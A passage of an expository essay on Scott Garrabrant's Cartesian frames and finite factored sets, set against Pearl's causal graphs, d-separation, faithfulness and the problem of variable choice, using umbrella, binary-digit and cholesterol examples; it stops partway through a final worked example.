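A person who acts today and again tomorrow is one agent in a frame, with a row for each plan covering both days. We can represent her position tomorrow by externalising what she does today. This requires each world to be a complete history. Each moment then corresponds to a partition of W that puts two histories in the same part if they agree up to that moment. The partitions become finer over time, from a single part containing every history before anything happens to a separate part for each history at the end.

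Garrabrant's example is a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, then Zoe chooses the second, then Yosef chooses the third. Zoe has four policies: she can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four rules for the third, which makes eight options:

| Yosef | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
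| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then reverse Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit in this frame. The column in which Zoe copies him contains both 000 and 110, so her digit depends on his choice, and an agent can never observe a property that it influences. Yet he sees her digit before he chooses the third digit.

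To represent this, we externalise the first digit. Yosef's options fall into two parts of four, one for each first digit. A function that picks one option from each part gives 4 × 4 = 16 new options. The environment now has 2 × 4 = 8 options, but many are duplicates. For example, if the first digit is 0, Zoe gets the same result by choosing 0 as by copying. After we remove the duplicates, there are four columns, one for each way the first two digits can turn out. The sixteen rows are all the ways to make the third digit depend on them. Four of the rows are:

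| Third digit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **always 1** | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| **copy the second** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| **copy the second if the first is 0, otherwise 0** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 |

Yosef has more options after losing a decision because the environment now fixes the first digit, so his rule for the third digit must cover both cases. In the original frame, each of his options fixed the first digit, so the rule only had to cover that case.

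Since every rule has a row, Yosef can respond to Zoe's digit in every possible way. Garrabrant therefore says that a variable V is observable after time T if the agent can observe V once we have externalised the partition T. We can compute Yosef's frame for each moment:

| What is settled | Yosef's options | Environment options | Digits he controls | Digits he observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 4 | first, third | none |
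| first digit | 16 | 4 | third | first, second |
| first two digits | 16 | 4 | third | first, second |
| all three digits | 1 | 8 | none | all |

The second and third rows of the table are the same, so Zoe's choice doesn't change Yosef's frame. He counts as observing her digit as soon as his first choice is over, even if she has not chosen yet. "Observable after time T" means that all the decisions he has left can depend on the variable, whether or not the information has reached him by then.

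Each of these frames represents Yosef from some moment onward. To represent only the Yosef who picks the first digit, we can externalise the other half of the choice, as we did with Alice's planner.

Garrabrant contrasts this view of time with one in which time eliminates worlds as it passes. On that view, once Yosef has chosen 0, we delete the four histories that begin with 1. He then has four options and two distinct columns, the same pattern as the person at the window. Deleting histories is closer to how we usually think about learning and deciding. Garrabrant prefers to keep all the histories and let time distinguish between them, which is why Yosef still needs a rule for the first digit he did not choose.

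### Why control shrinks and observation grows

The pattern in Yosef's case is general. We can externalise two partitions of W in the same frame, one for an earlier moment and a finer one for a later moment. Garrabrant proves that the later agent controls nothing that the earlier agent did not control, and that it observes everything the earlier agent observed. The later agent also cannot ensure or prevent anything that the earlier agent could not.

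The proof for control relies on the later agent being a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one. We can write an option of the later agent as x and an option of the earlier agent as (x, y), where y covers the decisions made between the two moments. If x keeps the world inside S whatever y and the rest of the environment are, then (x, y) does so for any y, so the earlier agent could already ensure S.

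Suppose the earlier agent can observe S, and the later agent wants to follow one option if S is true and another if it is false. Each option of the later agent is a rule that gives a course of action for each way the settled part of the choice could have gone. For each of these ways, the earlier agent had a conditional policy that combines the two options' courses of action. The later agent can combine these policies into one rule, which is among its options because externalising includes every such rule.

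Being part of a team does not guarantee the second result. Suppose a person and her friend share the decision about the umbrella. She picks a default, umbrella or none, and her friend decides whether to reverse it when it rains. Together they have all four policies of the person at the window, so as a team they observe rain. She alone does not, because she can't choose one default for rain and another for sun. When time passes, the agent can still respond because we externalise a settled part of the history and leave the agent with a response to every version of it.

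Garrabrant describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to condition on it.

### Who supplies the sequence

The modeller still has to provide the sequence of partitions. The result about control and observation holds for any sequence in which each partition refines the one before, even if it doesn't match the order in which things happen. We could treat the third digit of Yosef's number as settled first. Some of his rules for the third digit can then belong to the same part only if they share a first digit. For example, "0, then copy Zoe" and "1, then copy Zoe" give different third digits if Zoe copies him, so they end up in different parts. Externalising the third digit therefore also moves much of the first decision into the environment. Yosef then controls nothing and observes only the third digit.

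Yosef now controls less and observes more, as the result requires, but this sequence is not the order of play. The true order is a better trade for him, because he gives up control of one digit, gains the ability to respond to two, and keeps control of the third.

Garrabrant suggests collecting, for a given agent, all pairs of variables such that some subagent can choose the first while observing the second. We could then ask how detailed one variable can be for a given level of detail in the other. He thinks the resulting frontier looks a lot like time, and it would not require a sequence of partitions to start from, but he leaves the idea for future work. In his later theory of finite factored sets, he instead infers an order in time from a factorisation.

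## What Pearl's causal graphs take as given

A Cartesian frame does not determine which of several possible time orders is correct, so the modeller has to supply the order. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a method that can recover part of that order from statistics. It starts from a list of variables and the probability of every combination of their values, and it produces a causal graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. In the June 2021 interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told Filan that the part of this work he values most is in the second chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, on inferring temporal structure from statistical data.

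### A distribution and its graph

To see the method at work, we need more variables than umbrella and rain. Suppose we also record whether the person drops her keys at the front door. An umbrella takes up one hand, so she drops them more often when she carries one, and the weather affects her keys in no other way. The graph is:

rain → umbrella → keys

Let us make up some probabilities:

- it rains on 25% of days
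- she takes the umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of sunny days
- she drops her keys on 40% of days with the umbrella and 10% of days without it

A joint distribution gives a probability for each of the eight combinations of values. With this graph, we can calculate all eight from the five numbers above:

P(rain, umbrella, keys) = P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain) × P(keys | umbrella)

For example, the probability that it rains, she takes the umbrella and she drops her keys is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.09. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. A distribution factorises along a graph if it is the product of each variable's probability conditional on its parents. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines state an equivalent condition, the causal Markov principle, which says that once we know a variable's parents, we learn nothing more about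 it from any variable it does not influence. They apply the principle only to lists of variables that include every direct common cause of any two variables on the list.

### D-separation and faithfulness

In this example, rain and keys are conditionally independent given the umbrella. If we know that she has the umbrella, the chance that she drops her keys is 40% whatever the weather. If we don't know whether she has it, the weather helps us predict whether she drops her keys, because she does so on 37% of rainy days and 13% of sunny ones.

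Pearl's rule for finding such independences from the graph alone is called d-separation. To test whether a set Z of variables d-separates X from Y, we trace every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Z blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

- the path runs through a variable m in Z as a chain (→ m →) or a fork (← m →)
- the path contains a collider (→ m ←), and Z includes neither m nor anything that m influences

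Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path.

The condition for colliders is less intuitive. Suppose the person also drops her keys more often when she is in a hurry, which has nothing to do with the weather:

rain → umbrella → keys ← hurry

If we learn that she was in a hurry, we learn nothing about her umbrella. But if we already know that she dropped her keys, learning that she was not in a hurry makes it more likely that she was carrying the umbrella. Knowing the value of a collider makes its causes informative about each other.

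D-separation is sound and complete, meaning that Z d-separates X from Y exactly when X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024, *Factored Space Models*).

A particular distribution can have further independences by coincidence. Rain makes the person wet, but it also makes her take an umbrella, which keeps her dry. If the two effects balanced exactly, she would get wet equally often in rain and sun, so getting wet would be independent of rain. The faithfulness assumption rules this out by requiring every independence in the distribution to correspond to a d-separation in the graph. Spirtes gives a numerical version in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Suppose a unit of A adds x units to B, a unit of B adds y units to C, and a unit of A also adds z units to C directly. The effects of A on C cancel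 if xy = −z. He points out that for several standard families of models, the settings of the numbers that produce such coincidences have measure zero.

### Inferring the arrows

Suppose a researcher has long records of rain, umbrella, keys and hurry, but no graph. She assumes that the Markov principle and faithfulness hold, and that no hidden variable influences more than one of the four.

She first links each pair of variables that stay dependent whichever set of the others she conditions on, including the empty set. This leaves three links: rain–umbrella, umbrella–keys and keys–hurry. She then looks for colliders. Umbrella and hurry are independent but become dependent once she conditions on keys. This happens only if keys is a collider, so the arrows from umbrella and hurry both point to keys. She has therefore learned from observation alone that carrying an umbrella affects whether the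 person drops her keys.

Independences alone don't determine the direction of the link between rain and umbrella, because the graph with rain → umbrella and the graph with umbrella → rain imply the same ones. The researcher has to rely on other knowledge, such as the fact that umbrellas don't change the weather.

Algorithms do the same for longer lists of variables. Spirtes reports that two of them, PC and GES, identify a class of graphs that contains the true one as data grows without limit. Another algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes, but it needs more computation and leaves more possible graphs.

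### Interventions

*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2023) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with an old thermometer. Its needle points up whenever the sun is up. If we see the needle pointing up, we can conclude that the sun has risen, but we can't make the sun rise by pushing the needle. Researchers write do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside.

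To predict the effect of such an act from the graph, we delete the arrows into X, fix its value and leave every other factor of the distribution unchanged. On the days when the person chooses to take her umbrella, the probability of rain is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75%. If we make her carry it every day, the probability of rain stays at 25%, because the weather no longer influences whether she carries it. She then drops her keys on 40% of days.

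This calculation assumes that it makes no difference how we set the variable. Spirtes and Scheines find the assumption in all the standard accounts of intervention and argue that it is often false.

### Two kinds of factorisation

Factorising a distribution along a graph is different from factorising a set of worlds into variables. Umbrella and rain factorise W, but the distribution is not P(umbrella) × P(rain), because the person takes her umbrella far more often when it rains. The distribution is P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain), which is a factorisation along the graph rain → umbrella. Any distribution over two variables factorises along an arrow in either direction, by the definition of conditional probability.

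Rain and "getting wet" do not factorise W, but the graph rain → wet can still represent them, since P(wet | sun) can be zero.

Interventions bring the two notions closer together. Spirtes and Scheines assume that we can set variables to any combination of values, even one that never occurs in the population. To set the weather to sun and "getting wet" to yes, we would need a fifth world, perhaps one in which someone empties a bucket over her. A modeller who allows every such intervention needs at least one world for every combination of values. If the worlds differ only in the values of the listed variables, those variables already factorise the set of worlds before the modeller considers any probabilities.

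### Garrabrant's contrast with Pearl

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes a joint distribution as relational because it gives the probability that values occur together without specifying which variable responds to which. A causal graph is functional because it treats each variable as a response to its parents. Garrabrant wants to take a similar step from a Cartesian frame to control, observation, subagents and time.

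He imagines the world as one enormous static object. If we look closely at part of it, we may find we can compute the state of one thing from another, whatever the rest of the world is like. Which parts look like functions can depend on how we group things, and a method that starts from a list of variables has already chosen a grouping.

He put the disagreement more strongly to Filan, calling his own position "variable non-realism". On this view, a variable is only the information it contains. If a graph has separate nodes for "is it raining?" and "is it sunny?", the modeller has to decide which one has an arrow to the umbrella. If variables are partitions of W, the two questions are the same variable, so the modeller doesn't have to choose between them.

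### A variable and its coarser version

The difficulty is not limited to exact copies. Suppose we record the weather as sun, drizzle or downpour, and we also record whether it is raining. The second variable is a function of the first, with less detail. The person only checks whether it is raining, so she takes her umbrella on 90% of days with drizzle and 90% of days with a downpour. Three things are then true:

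- if we know whether it is raining, the exact weather gives us no further information about the umbrella
- if we know the exact weather, "is it raining?" gives us no further information about the umbrella
- the weather and the umbrella are dependent

No causal graph with these three variables as its nodes satisfies both the Markov principle and faithfulness. An arrow between two variables is a path that no set of other variables can block, so under faithfulness the first fact rules out an arrow between exact weather and umbrella, and the second rules out an arrow between rain and umbrella. The umbrella then has no arrows, so by the Markov principle it is independent of the weather, which contradicts the third fact.

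Garrabrant and colleagues give a more general version of the argument, in which the coarse variable is the average of several numbers and a third variable is a noisy measurement of that average. They also mention a gas, whose temperature is a function of its particles' kinetic energies. An existing extension of d-separation for deterministic variables, called D-separation with a capital D, does not cover their example either.

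A modeller can often avoid the problem by leaving out one of the variables. In the weather example, she can drop the exact weather without losing anything that matters to the umbrella. Garrabrant wants to keep both versions because of agents that reason about the future. Filan gives the example of a Go player who predicts what will happen if he makes a certain move. Suppose we treat the prediction as a coarser version of the outcome and draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction. The prediction influences the move and the move influences the outcome, so the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. Garrabrant suspects that such loops come from confusing a variable with its coarser copy, and he would place the coarser copy no later in time than the detailed one.

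Predictions can be wrong, however, so a prediction is not strictly a function of the outcome. Garrabrant accepts this but replies that a simplified model may still treat the two as deterministically related. He is unsure, though, whether determinism is his real disagreement with Pearl.

### The ambiguity of total cholesterol

Coarse variables also cause trouble for interventions. Spirtes and Scheines use a hypothetical example with two types of cholesterol. HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it, but researchers measure only the total:

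| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium by making HDL high and LDL low, the risk of heart disease is 10%, but if she makes HDL low and LDL high, it is 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the variable doesn't determine how the underlying variables were set.

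An observational study would give a different figure again. In their example, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. People with a medium total therefore mostly have high LDL, and 61% of them have heart disease. A randomised trial would also produce a single number, but that number would depend on which treatment the doctors happened to use, and the trial would not reveal this dependence. Spirtes and Scheines say it would be more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, to assign probabilities to the underlying manipulations, or to answer "can't tell".

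The real history was similar. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers assigned patients to different diets to change their total cholesterol. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

The ambiguity can also lead a discovery algorithm to a wrong result. Suppose high HDL raises the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of Disease 2 from 30% to 80%. The researchers record both diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL. The diseases are independent, but they become dependent among people with medium total cholesterol, because in that group high HDL implies low LDL. Umbrella and hurry followed the same pattern with the keys. An algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations would therefore infer that changing total cholesterol has no effect on either disease.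 But a drug that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL would greatly increase the risk of Disease 1.

In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium one and 80% for a high one. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, although its effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous. But this version violates faithfulness, because heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given the total, and a graph with arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease does not imply that independence. The standard faithfulness assumption therefore excludes the case in which the coarse variable works best, so Spirtes and Scheines have to modify the assumption.

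In a Cartesian frame, the doctor's options would be treatments, such as a drug that raises HDL and one that raises LDL. Both might guarantee medium total cholesterol, but their rows would still differ if the worlds specified whether the patient had heart disease. The modeller does not need an option called "set total cholesterol to medium", but she must already know that both treatments exist.

### Criteria for choosing variables

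Philosophers and statisticians who work with causal graphs recognise this problem. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what in a system. He argues that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing variables within an interventionist theory, which explains causes in terms of what would happen if we intervened on them. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* applies this approach to the cholesterol study and judges total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause.

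This verdict seems right, but we can reach it only once we know about HDL and LDL. A researcher who has measured only total cholesterol might suspect from conflicting trials that the variable is bad, without learning which variables to use instead.

Spirtes shows that the number of variables an intervention manipulates can depend on which variables we choose, even when no information is lost. Take two particles with positions P₁ and P₂ along a line, and define C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. The pair (C, D) contains the same information as the pair (P₁, P₂). Let P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. If we move only the first particle, to position 0, we manipulate one position variable but change both C and D, to 3 and 6. Conversely, if we change only C, to 4, both particles have to move, to positions 0 and 4.

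Similarly, if the person in the umbrella worlds puts down her umbrella while it keeps raining, she changes one variable if we describe the worlds by umbrella and rain, but two if we describe them by umbrella and match.

The new description can also violate the Markov principle. If P₁ and P₂ are independent and have equal variance, C and D have a correlation of 0.8. Neither C nor D causes the other, and Spirtes argues that they have no common cause either. The positions are not causes of C and D, since C and D only redescribe them at the same moment.

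Spirtes finds it plausible that the positions are the right variables for the particles, because the particles are in different places. Changing C alone would mean moving both at once in exactly the right proportion, which no reliable mechanism could do if they were far enough apart. But he notes that many variables have no such separation in space. Inflation and gross domestic product describe the same economy, and IQ and personality describe the same person. He adds that one drug might change LDL alone, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between the two types the same, so which variable we can manipulate by itself could depend on the drug.

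Others doubt that the interventionist theory can settle which variables to use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the theory places no effective constraints on variables, and so either fails to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* relies on more practical reasons, such as which measurements and modelling techniques are available. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, but later removed this condition from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the earlier view on the grounds that the theory is meant to help people reason about manipulation.

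Garrabrant is closest to this last position, since he also wants to allow for more than one set of variables. Woodward's criteria still matter to his project because a theory that derives variables from worlds has to explain why some variables, like HDL and LDL, are more useful than others.

### Separate models for separate levels

Another reply is to put the detailed and coarse variables in separate graphs. Researchers on causal abstraction build a causal model for each level and study the functions that relate them. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* defines the relationship as an exact transformation if intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result gives the same answer as coarsening first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. A model containing only total cholesterol and heart disease meets this condition when the risk depends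 only on the total. It fails with the risks of 10% and 80%, because two detailed interventions with different effects correspond to the same coarse one.

We can coarsen a Cartesian frame without such a test because the agent keeps its original options. If two treatments lead to different coarse worlds, they remain separate rows. A coarse causal model replaces the options as well as the outcomes, so it has to satisfy a stricter condition.

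*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) tries to relax a related requirement, the abstract invariance condition. Roughly, detailed values that the coarse variable merges must have the same effects. The paper's cholesterol example has four yes-or-no variables: an unhealthy diet, high HDL, high LDL and heart disease. Diet influences both types of cholesterol, and apart from random exceptions, heart disease occurs when LDL is high and HDL is not. Merging HDL and LDL into total cholesterol violates the condition.

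If we drop the condition but still want a single number for the effect of a medium total, that number must depend on how often people reach that total in each way. The 61% in Spirtes and Scheines's example uses the proportions in the general population, so it would be a poor prediction for a new drug that acted only on HDL.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues suggest that variables are divided into separate models because graphs cannot faithfully represent deterministic relationships between levels. They prefer a single framework for all the variables, based on factored sets. Separate models may be enough for many purposes. For example, a doctor can use one model for total cholesterol and another for its components, as long as she knows when the first becomes unreliable. An agent that reasons about its own predictions is a harder case, because its coarse prediction and the detailed outcome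 influence each other through its action.

### Learning the variables from raw data

Researchers in causal representation learning try to learn the causal variables from data instead of choosing them by hand. For example, the data may be the pixels of an image, while the causal variables are the positions of the objects in it. An algorithm then has to find functions of the pixels that behave like causes and effects. This is close to Garrabrant's aim, but the learned variables are again deterministic functions of the given ones, so a faithful graph generally cannot contain both sets.

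Many results in this field show that a model is identifiable, which means that the data and some assumptions single out one model of a certain type. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that such a model can still make wrong predictions about interventions. In its version of the cholesterol example, the only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease. They are correlated, so the graph needs an arrow between them. The paper considers one intervention that changes the average of each variable and argues that the graph is wrong whichever way the arrow points, so there may be no adequate causal graph for these two variables.

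To judge whether learned variables are causal, we therefore have to specify which real actions count as interventions on them. The modeller has to provide this information, much as she provides the rows of a Cartesian frame.

### Agents in causal graphs

Causal graphs can also help identify agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Ramana Kumar, who had corrected Garrabrant's claim about control, co-wrote the paper.

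To make this precise, they add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which represents how the ordinary variable responds to its parents. For the person with the umbrella, one mechanism determines how she decides whether to take it, and another determines how well umbrellas keep people dry. Suppose we replace every umbrella in town with a leaky one and give her time to find out. If she stops carrying hers, the mechanism behind her choice has responded to a change in the mechanism behind getting wet. This is evidence that she carries the umbrella to stay dry. By contrast, an awning with a sensor that opens it whenever it rains would keep opening even if its fabric were full of holes.

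Kenton and colleagues also give algorithms that use the results of such experiments to draw a causal graph and then label the decisions and goals in it. The theory of Cartesian frames has no comparable test. But Kenton and colleagues need a list of variables at the start and a way to intervene on the mechanisms. If the list left out how well umbrellas work, the experiments might not distinguish the person from the awning.

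The umbrella example gives some support to the claim about causal variables in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, because the same person can pass the test with one list of variables and fail it with another. However, she fails with the shorter list because it omits a fact that affects her behaviour, so we have a reason to prefer the longer one.

### What a frame would need to work with data

Pearl's method has several advantages over Cartesian frames. It includes probabilities, which frames lack, and researchers can estimate these from data. Algorithms can also infer some of the graph's arrows. Garrabrant gives no procedure for finding a frame from observations.

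Going from a causal model to a frame is easier. Suppose the person decides whether to carry the umbrella before she sees the weather, and the model also includes whether she drops her keys. On any given day, her keys can depend on the umbrella in four ways: she drops them in either case, in neither case, only with the umbrella, or only without it. Combining these with rain or sun gives eight columns. The two rows are do(umbrella) and do(no umbrella), and each cell contains the resulting world. A column thus specifies what would happen under each option, as in the pessimist's frame.

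Data can't fully determine how likely these columns are. She drops her keys on 40% of days with an umbrella and 10% of days without. These figures imply that on 30% to 40% of all days, she would drop them only if she had the umbrella. To narrow this range, we would have to see the same day both with and without the umbrella. A frame can therefore include distinctions that no experiment on these variables can settle, even with unlimited data.

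Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, connected frames with probabilities in the post *Cartesian frames as generalised models* (February 2021). A generalised model consists of a set of features, a set of worlds that assign values to these features, and probabilities for the worlds. A feature is much like a variable, with a name and a range of possible values. The umbrella frame can be put into this form with three features: the person's option, the environment's option and the resulting world. Of the 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, only four are possible, such as (u, r, ur). The third feature is a function of the other two, which causes no difficulty because the model leaves out the impossible combinations.

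The translation requires us to add probabilities and a list of features. To assign a probability to (u, r, ur), we need to know how likely the person is to take her umbrella, whereas a frame treats this as her free choice. A generalised model therefore brings frames closer to statistics, but it also brings back given variables, which Garrabrant tries to avoid in his later work on factored sets.

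## Deriving variables from a set of worlds with finite factored sets

A causal graph needs a list of variables, and a Cartesian frame needs the sets A and E. In 2021 Garrabrant proposed a theory that starts with only a finite set of worlds and facts about which partitions of that set are independent. Every partition counts as a variable, and the aim is to work out which variables are basic and which are built from others.

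In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant says that Pearl is "kind of cheating", because starting from "given a collection of variables" skips much of the work. The four umbrella worlds have fifteen partitions, and many of these are functions of others, as "is it raining?" is a function of the exact weather. A faithful graph generally cannot contain such variables together, so instead of applying Pearl's method to all the partitions at once, Garrabrant replaces the graph with a different structure.

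### Factors and histories

A finite factored set is a pair F = (S, B), where S is a finite set and B is a factorisation of S. The partitions in B are called factors. Garrabrant told Filan that he mostly thinks of them as independent sources of randomness. If X influences Y, a causal graph has a node for each, whereas a factored set has one factor for whatever determines X and another for the extra randomness that goes into Y once X is known.

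Suppose the person looks at the sky each morning and takes her umbrella if it rains, but sometimes makes a mistake. The two sources of randomness are the weather and her mistakes. She makes a mistake exactly when the umbrella does not match the weather, so "does she make a mistake?" is the same partition as match. We can therefore use the four umbrella worlds as S and let B = {rain, match}, which leaves umbrella as a variable that is not a factor.

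The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. More exactly, it is the smallest set H ⊆ B such that any two worlds that agree on every factor in H lie in the same part of X. For B = {rain, match}, some of the histories are:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| the trivial partition | no factors |
| rain | {rain} |
| match | {match} |
| umbrella | {rain, match} |
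| getting wet | {rain, match} |
| which world? | {rain, match} |

The other nine partitions also have the history {rain, match}.

This definition assumes that there is a single smallest set of factors that determines X. There is one because, if two sets of factors C and D each determine X, the factors they share also determine X. To prove this, suppose that the worlds s and t agree on every factor that C and D share. Let r be the world that copies s on the factors in C and t on all the others. This world exists because factors can take any combination of values. Since r agrees with s on C, r and s lie in the same part of X. Since r also agrees with t on D, r and t lie in the same part too. So s and t lie in the same part, which means that the shared factors determine X. Garrabrant calls the function that builds worlds like r the chimera function, because it fuses the properties of different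 worlds.

The argument would fail if we used umbrella, rain and match together as factors. We could then determine umbrella either from itself or from rain and match, and these two sets of factors don't overlap.

### Before and orthogonal

Garrabrant defines order and independence from histories:

- X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains some further factor
- X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common

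In the example, rain and match are orthogonal, and both are strictly before umbrella. With B = {umbrella, rain} instead, match would come after the other two. The order therefore depends on the factorisation.

The talk illustrates the definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Let S be the set of all possible runs from a starting board of limited size. The starting board determines the whole run, so the questions "was this cell alive at the start?", one for each cell, factorise S. The history of "is this cell alive after t steps?" is a square of (2t + 1)² starting cells, so nine after one step and twenty-five after two. Two such questions are orthogonal if their squares do not overlap. One is strictly before another if its square is smaller and lies inside the other's. Garrabrant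 compares these histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have affected a point in space and time.

One variable is "before" another if the second depends on every factor the first depends on, so "before" does not always refer to clock time. If rain in Leeds and rain in York are two factors, then "did it rain in Leeds today?" is strictly before "in how many of the two cities did it rain today?", although both questions concern the same day. A coarser version of a variable is never later than the detailed version, because anything that determines the detailed version also determines the coarser one.

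We can also define the order without mentioning histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Garrabrant considers this a natural way to understand time even outside his theory.

The talk matches each notion with one of Pearl's:

| Causal graphs | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|
| a given list of variables | all partitions of a set |
| the graph | the factored set |
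| a directed path from X to Y | X is before Y |
| X and Y have no common ancestor | X and Y are orthogonal |
| d-separation | conditional orthogonality |

The table has no counterpart for the arrows in a causal graph, which represent direct influence. If X is before Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z, so "before" corresponds to being an ancestor rather than a parent. Garrabrant sees this as an advantage for a future theory of continuous time, in which there may always be another variable between any two.

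### Orthogonality under a condition

Learning something about the world can make independent factors dependent. Suppose we know that the person has her umbrella, so the world is ur or us. If we then learn that it is raining, we can conclude that she made no mistake. The definition of a history has to account for this dependence.

Let E be a set of worlds. The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions for all worlds s and t in E:

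- if s and t agree on every factor in H, they lie in the same part of X
- the world that copies s on the factors in H and t on the other factors is also in E

The second condition requires that E does not link the factors in H to the other factors. For E = {ur, us}, the set {rain} fails this condition. If we take rain from ur and the mismatch from us, we get nr, which is not in E. The set {match} fails for the same reason, and the empty set fails the first condition. So h(rain | E) and h(match | E) each contain both factors. Without the second condition, {rain} and {match} would both qualify for h(rain | E), since each determines rain within E, and there would be no smallest set.

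X and Y are orthogonal given E if their conditional histories share no factor. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if they are orthogonal given each part of Z. Rain and match are therefore orthogonal, but not given umbrella, just as two causes become informative about each other once we know the value of a collider.

The keys show the opposite pattern. The person drops them on 40% of days with an umbrella and 10% of days without one. We can represent this with a third factor, which determines how her grip works on a given day:

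- on 10% of days she drops her keys in either case
- on 30% of days she drops them only if she has the umbrella
- on 60% of days she drops them in neither case

S now has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 worlds. Without conditioning, the history of keys contains all three factors, so keys and rain are not orthogonal. But once we know whether she has the umbrella, grip alone determines whether she drops her keys. The conditional history of keys is {grip} and that of rain is {rain, match}, so keys and rain are orthogonal given umbrella. D-separation gives the same answer for the graph rain → umbrella → keys.

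Conditional orthogonality also works when some variables are functions of others. Let the factors be match and the exact weather, which can be sun, drizzle or downpour. Given the exact weather, "is it raining?" has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to umbrella. Given "is it raining?", the history of umbrella is {match}, so umbrella is orthogonal to the exact weather. But umbrella and the weather are not orthogonal without conditioning. These are the three facts that no faithful causal graph could represent together.

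The reason is that conditional orthogonality, unlike d-separation, does not satisfy a rule called the intersection axiom. The axiom lets us infer from the first two facts that the weather and umbrella are independent. Garrabrant argues in the talk that nobody should have wanted the axiom, because it fits badly with deterministic relationships.

### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far has involved probability, apart from the figures for the keys. A probability distribution on F is a distribution P on S in which the factors are independent:

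P(s) = the product, over all factors b in B, of P(the part of b that contains s)

For example, P(ur) = P(rain) × P(match). The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every probability distribution on F. As an equation, the condition is that

P(x ∩ z) × P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) × P(z)

for every such distribution and all parts x, y and z of X, Y and Z.

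The proof translates sets of worlds into polynomials. Suppose rain and sun have probabilities r and s, and a match and a mismatch have probabilities m and d. The set of worlds with rain has the polynomial rm + rd, which factors into r(m + d), a part about the weather times a part about mistakes. The set of worlds with an umbrella has the polynomial rm + sd, which we cannot factor in this way. If the equation in the theorem holds for every distribution, it holds as an identity between polynomials. A polynomial has only one factorisation into parts that cannot be factored further, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the conditional histories of X and Y have no factor in common.

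The theorem covers all distributions, but a single distribution can have extra independences. If the person makes mistakes on exactly half of all days, her umbrella is independent of the weather, although the two are not orthogonal. To infer orthogonality from data, we have to assume that the independences we observe are not coincidences. Pearl's method requires the faithfulness assumption for the same reason.

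### An inference from two variables

Let X be 1 if it rains, with probability 0.2. Let Z be 1 if the person makes a mistake, with probability 0.1, independently of the weather. She has her umbrella (Y = 1) when exactly one of X and Z is 1. Someone who records only the weather and the umbrella sees these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 (no umbrella) | Y = 1 (umbrella) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0 (sun)** | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
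| **X = 1 (rain)** | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 |

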